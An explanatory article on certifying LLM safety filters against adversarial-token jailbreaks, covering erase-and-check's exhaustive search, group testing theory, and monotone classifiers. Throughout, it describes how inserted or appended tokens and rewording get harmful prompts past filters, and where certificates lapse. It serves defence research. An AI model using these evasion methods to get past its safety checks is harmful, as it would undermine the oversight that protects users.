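# Can group testing make exhaustive search for adversarial tokens tractable for safety certification?

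## What does erase-and-check guarantee, and why does its search grow so fast?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. Many operators also run a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels a text harmful or safe before the model receives it. In *SoK*, a survey of such external checks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) judge a filter by the attacks it misses, the delay it adds and the share of innocent requests it blocks.

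Both layers have a well-known weakness. An attacker can leave a harmful request unchanged and add tokens, often gibberish chosen by a search algorithm, until the filter labels the whole text safe. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) note in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* that a single optimised string at the end of a prompt got past the safety training of GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. Most defences rest on experiments, so they are known to work only against the attacks tested. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the verdict on a given prompt.

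Erase-and-check was first posted in September 2023 and presented as the first defence of this kind with a certificate. Its proof relies on an exhaustive search. It erases suspect tokens in every possible combination and runs the filter on what remains each time, which can take more than a billion runs for a prompt of modest length. Group testing, a family of methods that find a few bad items among many by testing pools instead of single items, seems a natural way to reduce the number of runs. Whether it can do so without losing the proof depends on what the exhaustive search achieves.

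### The procedure, on a harmless example

Suppose a film website wants to keep endings secret, so its filter treats any request for an ending as "harmful". The filter correctly flags "Tell me how the film ends". An attacker then adds two nonsense words, and the filter labels "Tell me how the film ends teapot violet" as safe.

The defender sees only this longer text, the received prompt. Counting each word as one token, its length is N = 8. Two tokens are inserted and six are clean, but the defender does not know which are which, or whether anyone has inserted anything. The defender chooses in advance the largest number of inserted tokens to allow for, d. Here d = 2 is enough.

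Erase-and-check first runs the filter on the full prompt. If the filter labels it harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt and stops. Otherwise, it removes a set of tokens (the erasure set) and runs the filter on the remaining tokens (the retained set) in their original order. It repeats this with the other erasure sets and passes the prompt only if the filter labels every version safe. Each call to the filter on one text is a query.

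Which erasure sets the procedure has to try depends on where the attacker can put tokens. The designers distinguish three attack modes:

- In suffix mode the attacker can only add tokens at the end. The defender erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d. The example takes three queries, including the one on the unaltered text, and the third is on "Tell me how the film ends".
- In insertion mode the attacker can place one unbroken block anywhere, as in "Tell me teapot violet how the film ends". The defender erases every block of up to d neighbouring tokens. That is eight single tokens and seven adjacent pairs, so 16 queries in all.
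- In infusion mode the attacker can scatter tokens, as in "Tell teapot me how the violet film ends". The defender erases every set of up to d tokens, adjacent or not: eight singles and 28 pairs, for 37 queries.

Infusion includes the other two as special cases. An intermediate case allows k separate blocks of up to d tokens each, and its number of queries grows roughly as (Nd)^k.

### The certificate and its proof

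If the filter labels a harmful prompt P as harmful, erase-and-check will also reject any prompt X that an attacker makes by inserting at most d tokens into P in a pattern the mode allows. The procedure tries every erasure set of that size and shape, so one of the sets it tries is exactly the positions of the inserted tokens. Erasing those tokens leaves P, which the filter labels harmful, so the procedure rejects X.

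The argument does not depend on how the attacker chose the tokens. The attacker may know d and every parameter of the filter, and may have unlimited computing power. These advantages help only with the other queries, and erase-and-check still flags the prompt even if the attacker fools the filter on all of them.

Some filters answer partly at random, as a language model does when it samples its words. The same reasoning then holds for probabilities: erase-and-check rejects X with at least the probability that the filter flags P. Averaged over a collection H of harmful prompts, this gives the theorem in its published form:

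E[erase-and-check rejects X] ≥ E[filter flags P], with P drawn from H.

The filter's detection rate on clean harmful prompts is therefore a lower bound on the detection rate of the whole procedure under attack. The defender can measure this bound without building an attack, by running the filter once on each clean harmful prompt and counting the detections. The bound does not depend on d, so raising d protects against larger attacks at the same certified rate. But it also requires more queries and gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm by calling a safe text harmful.

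If a filter always gives the same answer to the same text, a certified rate of 92% means that 92% of the harmful prompts have a full certificate, not that every prompt is 92% protected. The remaining 8% have no certificate, and the filter misses them even without an attacker.

The proof also does not identify the inserted tokens, and the certificate does not need it to. Khachaturov and Mullins describe erase-and-check as a way to pinpoint the adversarial snippet, and it may sometimes do that. But the filter might well flag "Tell me how the film ends teapot", where one nonsense word survives, or "Tell me how film ends teapot", where an innocent word is missing too. A harmful verdict on a shortened version shows only that the filter flags that version, not that the erased tokens were the attacker's. The procedure can, however, rule an attack out. If every query comes back safe, and the filter's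 answers are repeatable, then the received prompt is not a harmful prompt that the filter recognises plus at most d inserted tokens in the chosen mode.

### What the certificate does not cover

The proof works because some erasure restores the original text exactly. Where no erasure does, it lapses.

Substitution is the simplest attack outside the guarantee. If the attacker replaces "film" with "flim", erasing the misspelt word leaves "Tell me how the ends". The filter may or may not flag that, and we can't infer which from its measured accuracy on complete prompts. Deleting a word creates the same problem. The designers leave certificates for attacks that alter the harmful prompt itself to later work. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to defend against substitution by taking a majority vote over random subsets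 of the prompt.

Rewording is even further outside the guarantee. "What happens in the last ten minutes?" is a request for the ending with no inserted tokens, so there is nothing useful to erase. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that the guarantee does not apply when the harm lies in the wording as a whole and no erasure recovers a recognisable harmful request.

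The third gap is that the certificate covers only attacks of up to d inserted tokens. If d = 2 and the attacker inserts three, every version the filter checks still contains at least one of them. Erase-and-check may still catch the prompt, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Similarly, a suffix-mode certificate does not hold if the attacker inserts even one token at the front.

Within these limits, though, the certificate only requires the filter to recognise the harmful prompt in its original form. The filter does not have to cope with gibberish or recognise a harmful prompt with words missing. The search is so large because this requirement is so weak.

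### Counting the queries

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens out of N. The counts below follow from the definitions of the modes and include the query on the unaltered prompt.

| Attack mode | Number of queries T | N = 100, d = 3 | N = 100, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | d + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| One insertion | 1 + Nd − d(d − 1)/2 | 298 | 586 |
| Infusion | C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d) | 166,751 | 1,271,427,896 |

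Suffix mode needs on the order of d queries and insertion mode on the order of Nd, both manageable, but infusion mode needs far more. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, and up to three inserted tokens, it needs 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 queries. Doubling d to 6 raises that to about 1.27 billion.

Sets of exactly three tokens, the last term in the sum, make up 97% of the 166,751 queries. Going from d to d + 1 adds a term (N − d)/(d + 1) times as large as the previous one, so the term for four tokens is about 24 times as large as the term for three. The count also grows with prompt length, though less sharply. With d = 3, a prompt of 200 tokens needs 1,333,501 queries, eight times as many as one of 100. Khachaturov and Mullins call the method "exponentially computationally intensive", which is fair as a loose description of how infusion mode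 grows with d while d is small compared with N. For a fixed d, the count is a polynomial in N, roughly N^d divided by d factorial, and suffix mode grows only linearly. In the original design, only the filter runs repeatedly, not the language model it defends, as Khachaturov and Mullins write, and the filter can be a far smaller model.

Erase-and-check has to go through the entire list before it can let a safe prompt pass. On a harmful prompt, it can stop at the first harmful verdict, which usually comes on the first query if the prompt is unaltered. In most services nearly all traffic is innocent, so most prompts require the worst-case search shown in the table.

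Erasing exactly three tokens every time, and skipping the smaller erasure sets, would eliminate only 5,051 of the 166,751 queries and would break the proof. If the attacker inserted two tokens, every shortened version would lack at least one clean token, and the filter's accuracy on complete prompts doesn't guarantee that it would judge an incomplete one correctly.

Skipping even one erasure set is unsafe in principle. An extremely brittle filter might label only the clean prompt P harmful and every other text safe. It would classify P correctly, but if the procedure skipped the one erasure set that matches the inserted tokens, the filter would label every text it checked safe and the attack would succeed. A defender who knows only how the filter performs on clean harmful prompts cannot rule this out. Real filters are presumably much less brittle, but the certificate does not use that fact.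 When a prompt repeats a word, two erasure sets can leave the same text, which the filter needs to check only once. Any larger saving requires a further assumption about the filter.

### The original experiments

The original tests of erase-and-check used two filters, both now dated. One was Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned as a classifier. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful instructions, and ChatGPT wrote an equal number of safe ones.

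Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 clean harmful prompts, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 prompts held out from its training and validation. By the theorem, these are the certified detection rates in all three modes. The 100% deserves some caution because the test prompts came from the same collection as the training data. Even on prompts of this type, with no misses in 120 trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5% at the 95% confidence level. The proof does not depend on either model, so a better filter raises the certified rate without a new proof.

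The designers adapted both filters to shortened texts in ways that reduce false alarms. They instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" whenever a request was too short or incomplete. For DistilBERT, they added erased versions of safe prompts to the training data, labelled safe. They did not add erased versions of harmful prompts, reasoning that part of a harmful prompt need not be harmful. Neither change teaches the filter to recognise a harmful prompt with a few words missing, and the instruction to Llama 2 may make it more likely to miss one.

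In suffix mode, Llama 2 classified more than 97% of safe prompts correctly and DistilBERT more than 98%, for every d up to 30. In insertion mode, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster as d grew, and testing stopped at d = 12 because both accuracy and running time had worsened. In infusion mode, Llama 2 was tested only up to d = 3, on 100 prompts. DistilBERT, which was up to 40 times as fast in insertion mode, was tested at larger values of d. Its results on the 120 safe test prompts, using a single NVIDIA A100 GPU, were as follows.

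| Mode | d | Safe prompts labelled safe | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insertion | 0 | 100% | 0.02 |
| One insertion | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| One insertion | 20 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| One insertion | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Infusion | 0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Infusion | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Infusion | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Infusion | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

The accuracy figures are good. With 120 prompts, 98.3% means two false alarms and 99.2% means one. The running times, however, reflect very short prompts. The safe ones averaged just under 14 DistilBERT tokens, and the longest had 30. Insertion times barely change between d = 10 and d = 30 because once d exceeds a prompt's length, raising it further adds no new blocks to erase. The times would not stay flat for long prompts.

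A prompt of 14 tokens needs 106 queries in infusion mode for d = 2, 1,471 for d = 4 and 6,476 for d = 6. Dividing the measured infusion times by these counts gives roughly three or four milliseconds per query. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since the longest prompts in the set need many more queries than the average one. At three milliseconds per query, a prompt of 100 tokens would take about eight minutes with d = 3 and about 44 days with d = 6. These are extrapolations, and newer hardware would be faster, but even with a hundredfold speed-up, the d = 6 search would take more than ten hours for a single prompt.

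### The cost since 2023

"Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting" names running time as the main limitation of erase-and-check. It proposes three faster variants, which lack the certificate. Among them are RandEC, which checks a random sample of the erased versions, and GreedyEC, which erases one token at a time and keeps the most suspicious result. The paper lists reducing the number of filter evaluations as a direction for future work.

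Later papers treat the long running time as a reason to use other methods. In *Explain-Delete-Defend*, Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac judge erase-and-check too slow for real-time use and describe its running time as linear for suffixes, quadratic for insertions and combinatorial for infusions. ("Quadratic" fits if d grows along with the prompt. For a fixed prompt length, the number of insertion checks grows at most linearly in d.) Their alternative scores each token by its influence on the filter's "safe" verdict, deletes the top-scoring tokens all at once and runs the filter again. It caught up to 75% of attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but only by deleting 55% of the prompt. Djema and colleagues count this as two passes through the filter, which seems to omit the evaluations needed to estimate the scores by sampling. They acknowledge that their method has no worst-case guarantee comparable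 to erase-and-check's.

In a comparison of defences for Llama 3, Cheng and colleagues measured 4.20 seconds per prompt with erase-and-check and 0.85 seconds with no defence. They state neither the attack mode nor d, so the figure cannot be placed on the growth curve above, though a fivefold slowdown is far too small for infusion on long prompts. They also class erase-and-check as a heuristic and give it no certified accuracy, which is a mistake for any version that tries all the erasure sets. Khachaturov and Mullins avoid the search by training a classifier to find and remove the adversarial suffix, which brought the success rate of the suffix attacks they tried below 4%. Their method and that of Djema and colleagues use fewer queries than erase-and-check, but at the expense of the proof.

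## How does group testing find a few bad items with few tests?

Group testing is eighty years older than these shortcuts, and it can reduce the number of tests without giving up certainty. In 1943 the United States was screening many army conscripts for syphilis. An accurate blood test existed, but the disease was rare, so nearly every test came back negative and doctors learned very little from it. Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result would clear all of them, and a positive result would mean at least one was infected.

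Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), in their survey *Group Testing*, call the idealised version of this problem standard noiseless group testing. There are n items, of which k are defective. A test takes any pool of items and comes back positive exactly when the pool contains at least one defective, regardless of how many other items, good or defective, are in it. The model excludes wrong results, such as a negative result when an infection is too diluted to detect, and inhibitors, which are items that hide a positive result. The aim is to identify the defectives with as few tests T as possible.

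### Dorfman's scheme

In Dorfman's two-stage method, the tester divides n items into pools of size s and tests each pool, then individually tests every member of each positive pool. The first stage takes n/s tests. In the worst case, the k defectives all fall in different pools, so the second stage takes ks tests. The total, n/s + ks, is smallest when s = √(n/k), where it equals 2√(nk).

For 100 items with three defectives, that formula gives 34.6 tests. Testing 20 pools of five takes 20 tests, and testing each item in the positive pools takes at most 15 more, so 35 tests are always enough.

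The scheme is crude but practical, since it needs only two rounds of laboratory work. Aldridge and colleagues report that it was the most widely used form of pooling during the Covid-19 pandemic. The University of Cambridge used it to screen students in pools of about eight people who already mixed socially.

### The counting bound

How much better could a cleverer scheme do? Each test has two possible results, so T tests can produce at most 2^T different patterns of results. If two possible sets of defectives led to the same pattern, the tester could not tell them apart. A scheme that always succeeds therefore needs at least as many patterns as there are possible sets:

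2^T ≥ C(n, k), or equivalently T ≥ log₂ C(n, k).

This counting bound holds however the tester chooses the pools. When defectives are rare, it is close to k log₂(n/k) plus a term proportional to k. For n = 100 items and k = 3 defectives, there are 161,700 possible defective sets. Seventeen tests give only 131,072 result patterns, so at least 18 tests are necessary.

Accepting some chance of failure barely lowers the minimum number of tests. If all the possible sets are equally likely, Aldridge and colleagues show that T tests succeed with probability at most 2^T / C(n, k). In this example, 17 tests could succeed at most 81% of the time and 14 tests at most 10%, because removing a test halves the limit.

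If the tester knows only that at most three items are defective, the number of possible sets rises to 166,751. Erase-and-check's infusion mode makes the same number of queries for 100 tokens and d = 3, since both numbers count the ways to choose at most three items out of 100. Erase-and-check tries the possibilities one at a time. A well-chosen group test rules out about half of those that remain, and 18 halvings would be enough to get from 166,751 down to one.

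### Binary splitting

Adaptive testing, in which the tester chooses each pool after seeing the earlier results, can come close to the counting bound. Its basic tool is binary splitting, which works much like looking up a word in a dictionary by repeatedly opening the remaining pages at the middle.

Take 16 items, of which only number 11 is defective, though the tester doesn't know that.

1. Test all 16 together. The result is positive, so there is at least one defective.
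2. Test items 1 to 8. The result is negative, so all eight are good and there must be a defective among 9 to 16.
3. Test items 9 to 12. The result is positive.
4. Test items 9 and 10. The result is negative, so there must be a defective among 11 and 12.
5. Test item 11. The result is positive, and the tester has found a defective.

The tester then pools the other 15 items. That pool is negative, so there are no more defectives, and the search has taken six tests instead of 16. Negative results are as useful as positive ones in this search. The negative result in step 2 showed that items 9 to 16 contained at least one defective, without the tester having to test them separately.

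The example also shows that ruling out defectives takes far fewer tests than locating them. In the standard model, a single negative test of all the items together is enough to rule them out. More tests are needed only if that test is positive, to locate the defectives.

With several defectives, the tester repeats the procedure on the remaining items after finding each one. For 100 items, each round takes one test of the whole remaining set and at most seven more to halve it down to a single defective, since 2^7 = 128 is more than 100. Finding three defectives therefore takes at most 3 × (1 + 7) = 24 tests, and one more test shows that no defectives remain, for a total of at most 25. The tester doesn't have to know the number of defectives in advance.

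The first test of each round is usually a waste when there are many defectives, because a pool of everything is almost certain to be positive. Aldridge and colleagues describe a remedy based on the work of Frank Hwang: divide the items into k groups of size n/k before starting, and apply binary splitting to each group. A group then contains one defective on average, and the total falls to

k log₂(n/k) + O(k),

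where O(k) stands for a term that grows no faster than k. This matches the leading term of the counting bound, so very little room for improvement remains. At n = 100 and k = 3 the change saves only one test. For 10,000 items with 100 defectives it reduces the worst case from 1,501 tests to 900, and the counting bound is 804.

Pooling stops helping when defectives are common. According to the survey, Riccio and Colbourn proved that no adaptive scheme guaranteed to identify the defectives beats testing items one by one once about 37% of the items are defective.

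### Fixing the pools in advance

Adaptive testing is slow if each test takes a day, because the tests have to run one after another. Non-adaptive testing fixes all the pools beforehand, so the tests can run in parallel. The list of pools is called a design, and working out which items are defective from the results is called decoding.

A small design shows how this can work. Six items, A to F, go into four pools:

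| Pool | Items |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, D, F |
| 4 | C, E, F |

Suppose D is the only defective. Pools 2 and 3 are positive, and pools 1 and 4 are negative. The tester crosses out every item in a negative pool (A, B, C, E and F), which leaves D. The same procedure finds any single defective, because each item is in a different pair of pools.

This method fails when two items are defective. If A and B are defective, only pool 4 is negative. The tester crosses out C, E and F, leaving A, B and D, and wrongly identifies D as defective because A and B made both of its pools positive. If A and F are defective, every pool is positive and the tester can't cross out anything.

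A design avoids this problem for up to k defectives if it is k-disjunct, which means that for any k items and any other item, at least one pool contains the other item and none of the k. The six-item design is 1-disjunct but not 2-disjunct, because every pool that contains D also contains A or B.

A defective item never appears in a negative pool, so the tester never crosses one out. If there are at most k defectives, disjunctness guarantees that every good item appears in at least one pool without any of them. That pool is negative, so the tester crosses the item out, and only the defectives remain. Aldridge and colleagues call this decoding method COMP, short for combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit. Even when the design is too weak, COMP can err only by labeling good items defective.

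Zero-error testing, which has to find the right set in every case, needs only a slightly weaker property called separability, which means that every possible set of up to k defectives gives a different pattern of results. Decoding may then require a search through all the possible sets, which takes more computation but no more tests. However, the weaker property saves few tests. Chen and Hwang showed that a design that separates all sets of 2k defectives becomes k-disjunct after adding at most one pool, so the number of tests needed is of the same order for both kinds of design.

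### How many pools a disjunct design needs

The standard way to show that disjunct designs exist is to fill the pools at random. For k = 3, each item goes into each pool with probability 1/4. For any one item and three others, the chance that a given pool contains the first and none of the three is 1/4 × (3/4)³, or about 10.5%. There are 4 × C(100, 4), or about 15.7 million, ways to choose one item and three others from 100, and the design must contain such a pool for every choice. With enough pools, the expected number of choices that lack such a pool falls below one, so some design must cover every choice.

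The general form of this bound, in the survey, is about

T = e(k + 1) ln[(k + 1) C(n, k + 1)],

where e is 2.718… and ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 100 and k = 3 it comes to about 180 tests, which is worse than testing all 100 items singly. The formula rounds the 10.5% down to 9.2% for convenience. Without the rounding the argument gives 149 tests, which is still worse.

Pooling with fixed tests can still work at this size, because 180 is only the number of tests at which one particular proof succeeds, and a structured design needs far fewer. Kautz and Singleton published a method in the 1960s that uses error-correcting codes, and a simple case of it covers this example. Each item is labeled with a pair of whole numbers (a, b), each from 0 to 10, which gives 121 labels, enough for 100 items. There are four rounds, x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, with 11 pools in each, numbered 0 to 10. In round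 x, an item goes into the pool whose number is the remainder when a + bx is divided by 11.

Two items can share a pool in at most one round, for the same reason that two straight lines cross at most once. Each good item is in four pools, and three defectives can turn at most three of them positive, so at least one pool is negative and shows that the item is good. The design is therefore 3-disjunct and uses 4 × 11 = 44 tests. Binary splitting uses only 25, but these 44 can all run at the same time.

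The number of pools needed grows quickly with k, because a k-disjunct design with more items than pools must have at least (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 pools. To prove this, we first remove any item that has a pool to itself, along with that pool, and repeat until no such item is left. Items still outnumber pools. Every remaining pool contains at least two items, so if an item were in only k pools, k other items could turn all of them positive. Each item must therefore be in at least k + 1 pools. Removing one item and all its pools leaves a (k − 1)-disjunct design, again with more items than pools, so we can repeat the argument. The successive steps remove at least k + 1 pools, then k, and so on down to 1, which adds up to at least (k + 1)(k + 2)/2.

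This bound, which the survey traces to Leonid Bassalygo, already grows as k². Two papers improved it in October 2026. *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (Huang and Liu, 2026) raised it to k² + k + 2. *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (Hu and Zhang, 2026) then showed that a k-disjunct design with fewer tests than items needs at least (k + 1)² tests, as Erdős, Frankl and Füredi had conjectured in 1985. This replaces the bound of about 0.864(k + 1)² in the survey's May 2026 edition. It cannot be improved in general, because designs with exactly (k + 1)² tests exist whenever k + 1 is a power of a prime.

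For k = 3, the new bound is 16, below the counting bound of 18, so it adds nothing to the running example. But with nine defectives among 100 items, the bound reaches (9 + 1)² = 100, so a disjunct design for nine or more defectives needs at least as many tests as testing each item individually.

The number of tests must also grow with n. The best general constructions, such as one by Porat and Rothschild, use on the order of k² log n tests. The best lower bound for large n is on the order of k² log n / log k. Ugo Vaccaro said the gap between the two is still open in a talk summarised in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026).

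### Accepting a small chance of error

The factor of k² arises when the pools are fixed in advance and must identify the bad items with certainty. With random pools, a tester who accepts a small probability of failure can use far fewer tests.

Fix the three defectives first and then draw the pools. For COMP to succeed, each of the 97 good items has to appear in at least one negative pool. A given pool contains a particular good item and no defectives with the same 10.5% probability as before. But now there are only 97 ways to fail instead of 15.7 million. The probability of any failure is at most

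(n − k) × [1 − p(1 − p)^k]^T,

where p is the probability of putting an item in a pool. With p = 1/4, 83 tests bring this below 1%.

The number of tests is about ek times the logarithm of the number of ways to fail. That logarithm is roughly (k + 1) ln n under the zero-error requirement and ln n under the small-error requirement, so the totals are of order k² log n and k log n. In *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees*, McMorrow and Scarlett (2025) note that exact zero-error recovery takes at least order k² tests, or order n if that is smaller, while order k log n is enough if the failure probability only has to shrink towards zero. They also note that order k log n can suffice even with zero error if the tester accepts a few misclassified items, as a health authority might when it quarantines some healthy people to be sure of including everyone infected.

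Orders of growth can mislead at small sizes, so it is worth putting the actual numbers side by side.

| Method | Guarantee | n = 100, k = 3 | n = 10,000, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tests | Certain | 100 | 10,000 |
| Dorfman's two stages | Certain | 35 | 2,000 |
| Repeated binary splitting | Certain | 25 | 1,501 |
| Binary splitting in k groups | Certain | 24 | 900 |
| Disjunct design | Certain | 44 or fewer | 10,000 |
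| Random pools with COMP | At most 1% error | 83 | 3,765 |
| Counting bound | Certain | 18 | 804 |

With 100 items, the structured design needs fewer tests than the random one, even though only the structured design's guarantee is certain. With 10,000 items and 100 defectives, the random design needs fewer, since (100 + 1)² is more than 10,000 and no disjunct design can use fewer tests than testing each item individually. Better random designs and decoders exist, and Aldridge and colleagues report that the best ones match the leading term of the counting bound as n grows, as long as k grows no faster than about n^0.409.

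### An adversary who has seen the design

Zero-error and small-error guarantees suit different opponents. According to the survey, *Recovering Simple Signals* (Gilbert, Hemenway and colleagues) treats zero-error testing as a game against an adversary who sees the design and then picks the defectives to make the decoder fail. A zero-error design has to work for every possible set of defectives, so it doesn't matter whether the set arises by chance or an adversary picks it. A small-error guarantee holds when the choice of defectives doesn't depend on the pools.

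The 44-test design shows how much this can matter. Suppose four of the 121 items are defective instead of three, and an adversary who knows the design chooses which four. The adversary can pick any good item, which is in four pools with ten other items each, and make one of those ten defective in each pool. All four pools then test positive, so COMP always wrongly labels the good item defective.

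If the four defectives are chosen at random, the same design usually works. Each of the 121 items can be trapped in 10⁴ ways, so at most 1.21 million of the 8.5 million possible sets of four, or about 14%, cause an error. The tester can get the same protection against an adversary by randomly assigning the labels to the items, provided that the adversary must choose the four defectives without knowing the assignment. Gilbert and colleagues also study intermediate cases, where the adversary sees the design but has limited computing power.

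Adaptive testing avoids the k² growth in the number of tests. Binary splitting finds any set of defectives with certainty, even if an adversary knows the procedure, because the tester chooses each pool based on earlier results. In the standard model, then, the number of tests grows as k² only when the pools are fixed in advance and must identify every set of defectives with certainty.

### From blood samples to tokens

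Group testing seems to translate easily to prompts. The items are the tokens of the received prompt, so n becomes N. The defectives are the inserted tokens, so k becomes d. A pool is a retained set, and a test is one query. Since the attacker inserted tokens to make the filter return "safe", a "safe" verdict is a positive test and means that the retained set contains at least one inserted token. A "harmful" verdict is a negative test and means that it contains none.

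In the film example, a "harmful" verdict on "Tell me how the film ends" would clear six words with one query. Earlier work has also run neural networks on pooled inputs. Aldridge and colleagues cite Liang and Zou, who merged images, sometimes 16 or more at a time, and ran a network on the mixture to detect whether any contained a given object.

If the translation is right, group testing would need far fewer queries than erase-and-check. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to three inserted, binary splitting would locate the inserted tokens in at most 25 queries and the fixed design in 44, compared with 166,751 for erase-and-check. With up to six inserted tokens, binary splitting would take at most 49 queries, and the same kind of fixed design, with seven rounds instead of four, would take 77. At three milliseconds per query, either method would finish in less than a quarter of a second, compared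 with 44 days for erase-and-check.

Locating the inserted tokens would also provide a certificate, because the defender could erase them and run the filter once more on what would then be the attacker's original prompt. Even the simplest scheme, running the filter on each token by itself, would take only 100 queries. All these figures assume that the filter behaves like Dorfman's blood test, so that its output on a retained set depends only on whether an inserted token is present.

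## What must be true of the filter before one query can stand for many?

A safety filter doesn't behave that way, as pools of one token show. The filter returns "safe" for "film" alone and for "teapot" alone, because a single innocent word contains no harmful request. In group testing terms, each of these verdicts would mean that the pool contains an inserted token, so the 100-query scheme would report every token of every prompt as the attacker's.

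The translation fails because a "safe" verdict can have two causes. An inserted token may be in the retained set and mislead the filter, or the query may have erased so much of the request that nothing harmful remains. The second cause has no equivalent in Dorfman's pools, where removing a healthy man's blood from a negative pool never turns it positive. Removing "ends" from "Tell me how the film ends", however, may well turn a harmful verdict into a safe one.

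Cleverer schemes such as binary splitting fail too. Suppose the defender applies it to "Tell me how the film ends teapot violet". The filter returns "safe" for the whole prompt, then for "Tell me how the", "Tell me" and "Tell", so the defender concludes that "Tell" is an inserted token. The next round wrongly picks out "me" in the same way. A defender who allows for two inserted tokens would then erase "Tell" and "me" and run the filter on "how the film ends teapot violet", which still contains both nonsense words.

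Pooling can work only if the defender knows something about how verdicts change as tokens come and go. The usual name for this kind of knowledge is monotonicity, but people use the word loosely, for assumptions with very different consequences:

- Full monotonicity means that adding text, whoever wrote it, never turns a harmful verdict into a safe one.
- Clean-token monotonicity means that adding clean tokens to other clean tokens never does so. It leaves open what inserted tokens do.
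- Inhibition means that any single inserted token left in the text hides the harm.

Full monotonicity and inhibition can't both hold for the same harmful prompt, because added tokens never hide harm under the first and always hide it under the second.

### If added text could never hide harm

Suppose full monotonicity holds and the filter labels a prompt P harmful. An attacker inserts any number of tokens anywhere in P to make X. Since X is P with text added, the filter labels X harmful as well. One query on the received prompt catches the attack, whatever the value of d.

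That query also replaces the exhaustive search. If the filter labels X safe, it must also label every shortened version of X safe, because restoring the erased tokens can't change a harmful label to a safe one. For 100 tokens and d = 3, one query replaces 166,751.

A fully monotone filter would have to flag harmless texts too. It is in effect a blocklist, because once it has flagged some words, it must flag every text that contains them in the same order, whatever comes between them. For example, if it flags "Tell me how the film ends", it must also flag "Tell me how the film festival ends", which doesn't ask for a spoiler.

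Negation causes the same problem, as does a warning placed before a request. "Do not tell me how the film ends" is a request to avoid spoilers, but it only adds one word to the harmful request "Do tell me how the film ends". In "Moderators should delete messages like this one: tell me how the film ends", the opening words turn the request into an example. A filter that considers context will label the whole message safe but its last six words harmful, which breaks full monotonicity. A filter could avoid this by ignoring context, but it would then keep moderators from discussing their own rules.

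Erase-and-check already has this weakness. With d = 1 in insertion mode, it erases "festival" from the innocent question, finds the forbidden request and rejects the prompt. Its certificate amounts to full monotonicity for up to d inserted tokens. The procedure imposes this property on a filter that doesn't have it, and false alarms like this one are among the consequences.

Current filters are not fully monotone, even when nobody is attacking them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two open models from OpenAI on 6,795 harmful queries, adding five Wikipedia passages to each query, as a system does when it looks up documents before answering. The added text changed the verdict on 10.9% of queries on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across the filters. About 72% of the changes were from harmful to safe. A single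 passage was enough to cause most of the effect, and randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts.

Each added passage was at least 1,000 characters long, so the experiment doesn't show how these filters react to two or three added words. But the passages were ordinary encyclopedia prose that nobody had optimised to deceive. If such prose can hide a harmful request from a filter, it isn't safe to assume full monotonicity in a filter that wasn't designed for it.

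### Building monotone classifiers, and what they cost

A developer could instead build a filter that is monotone by design. Malware researchers have built such detectors because they face a similar attacker, who can't easily remove the harmful code but can add any amount of harmless code. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that a detector resists all such additions if additions never lower any feature it measures and its score never falls when a feature rises. The paper also argues the converse, that any robust detector can take this form after suitable processing of its features. For a yes-or-no verdict, the converse follows immediately, because robustness to additions means that no addition changes the verdict from malicious to benign.

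Monotonicity and hard-to-reduce features both matter. In tests on Windows malware, none of eight attacks got past a monotone detector that used 40 hand-picked features that are hard to reduce. A monotone neural network on a standard feature set resisted attacks only 71.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% for an unconstrained network. The standard set includes features such as the proportion of each byte value in the file, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes.

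Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *More Is Never Less* that many ordinary detectors are easy to fool because they add up evidence for and against, so enough innocent material outweighs the malicious part. They note that Lowd and Meek got spam past filters this way more than twenty years ago by adding words typical of legitimate email. Their detector for Android apps, MalSets, avoids this problem. It turns each feature of an app into a list of 200 numbers and keeps only the highest value in each position across all the features. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but never lower them. The final score is a weighted sum of the maximums with no negative weights, so adding a feature can't lower the score either.

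The table compares four kinds of detector with and without the monotone constraint. F1 combines how much malware a detector catches with how often its alarms are right. The attacker has full knowledge of the detector and can add up to 100 pieces of benign code to each app.

| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Attacks that succeed, ordinary | Attacks that succeed, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
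| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

The constraint lowers F1 by between 20% and 65%, because a monotone detector can't count anything as evidence that an input is benign. This drop is more informative than the zeros, which follow from the proof.

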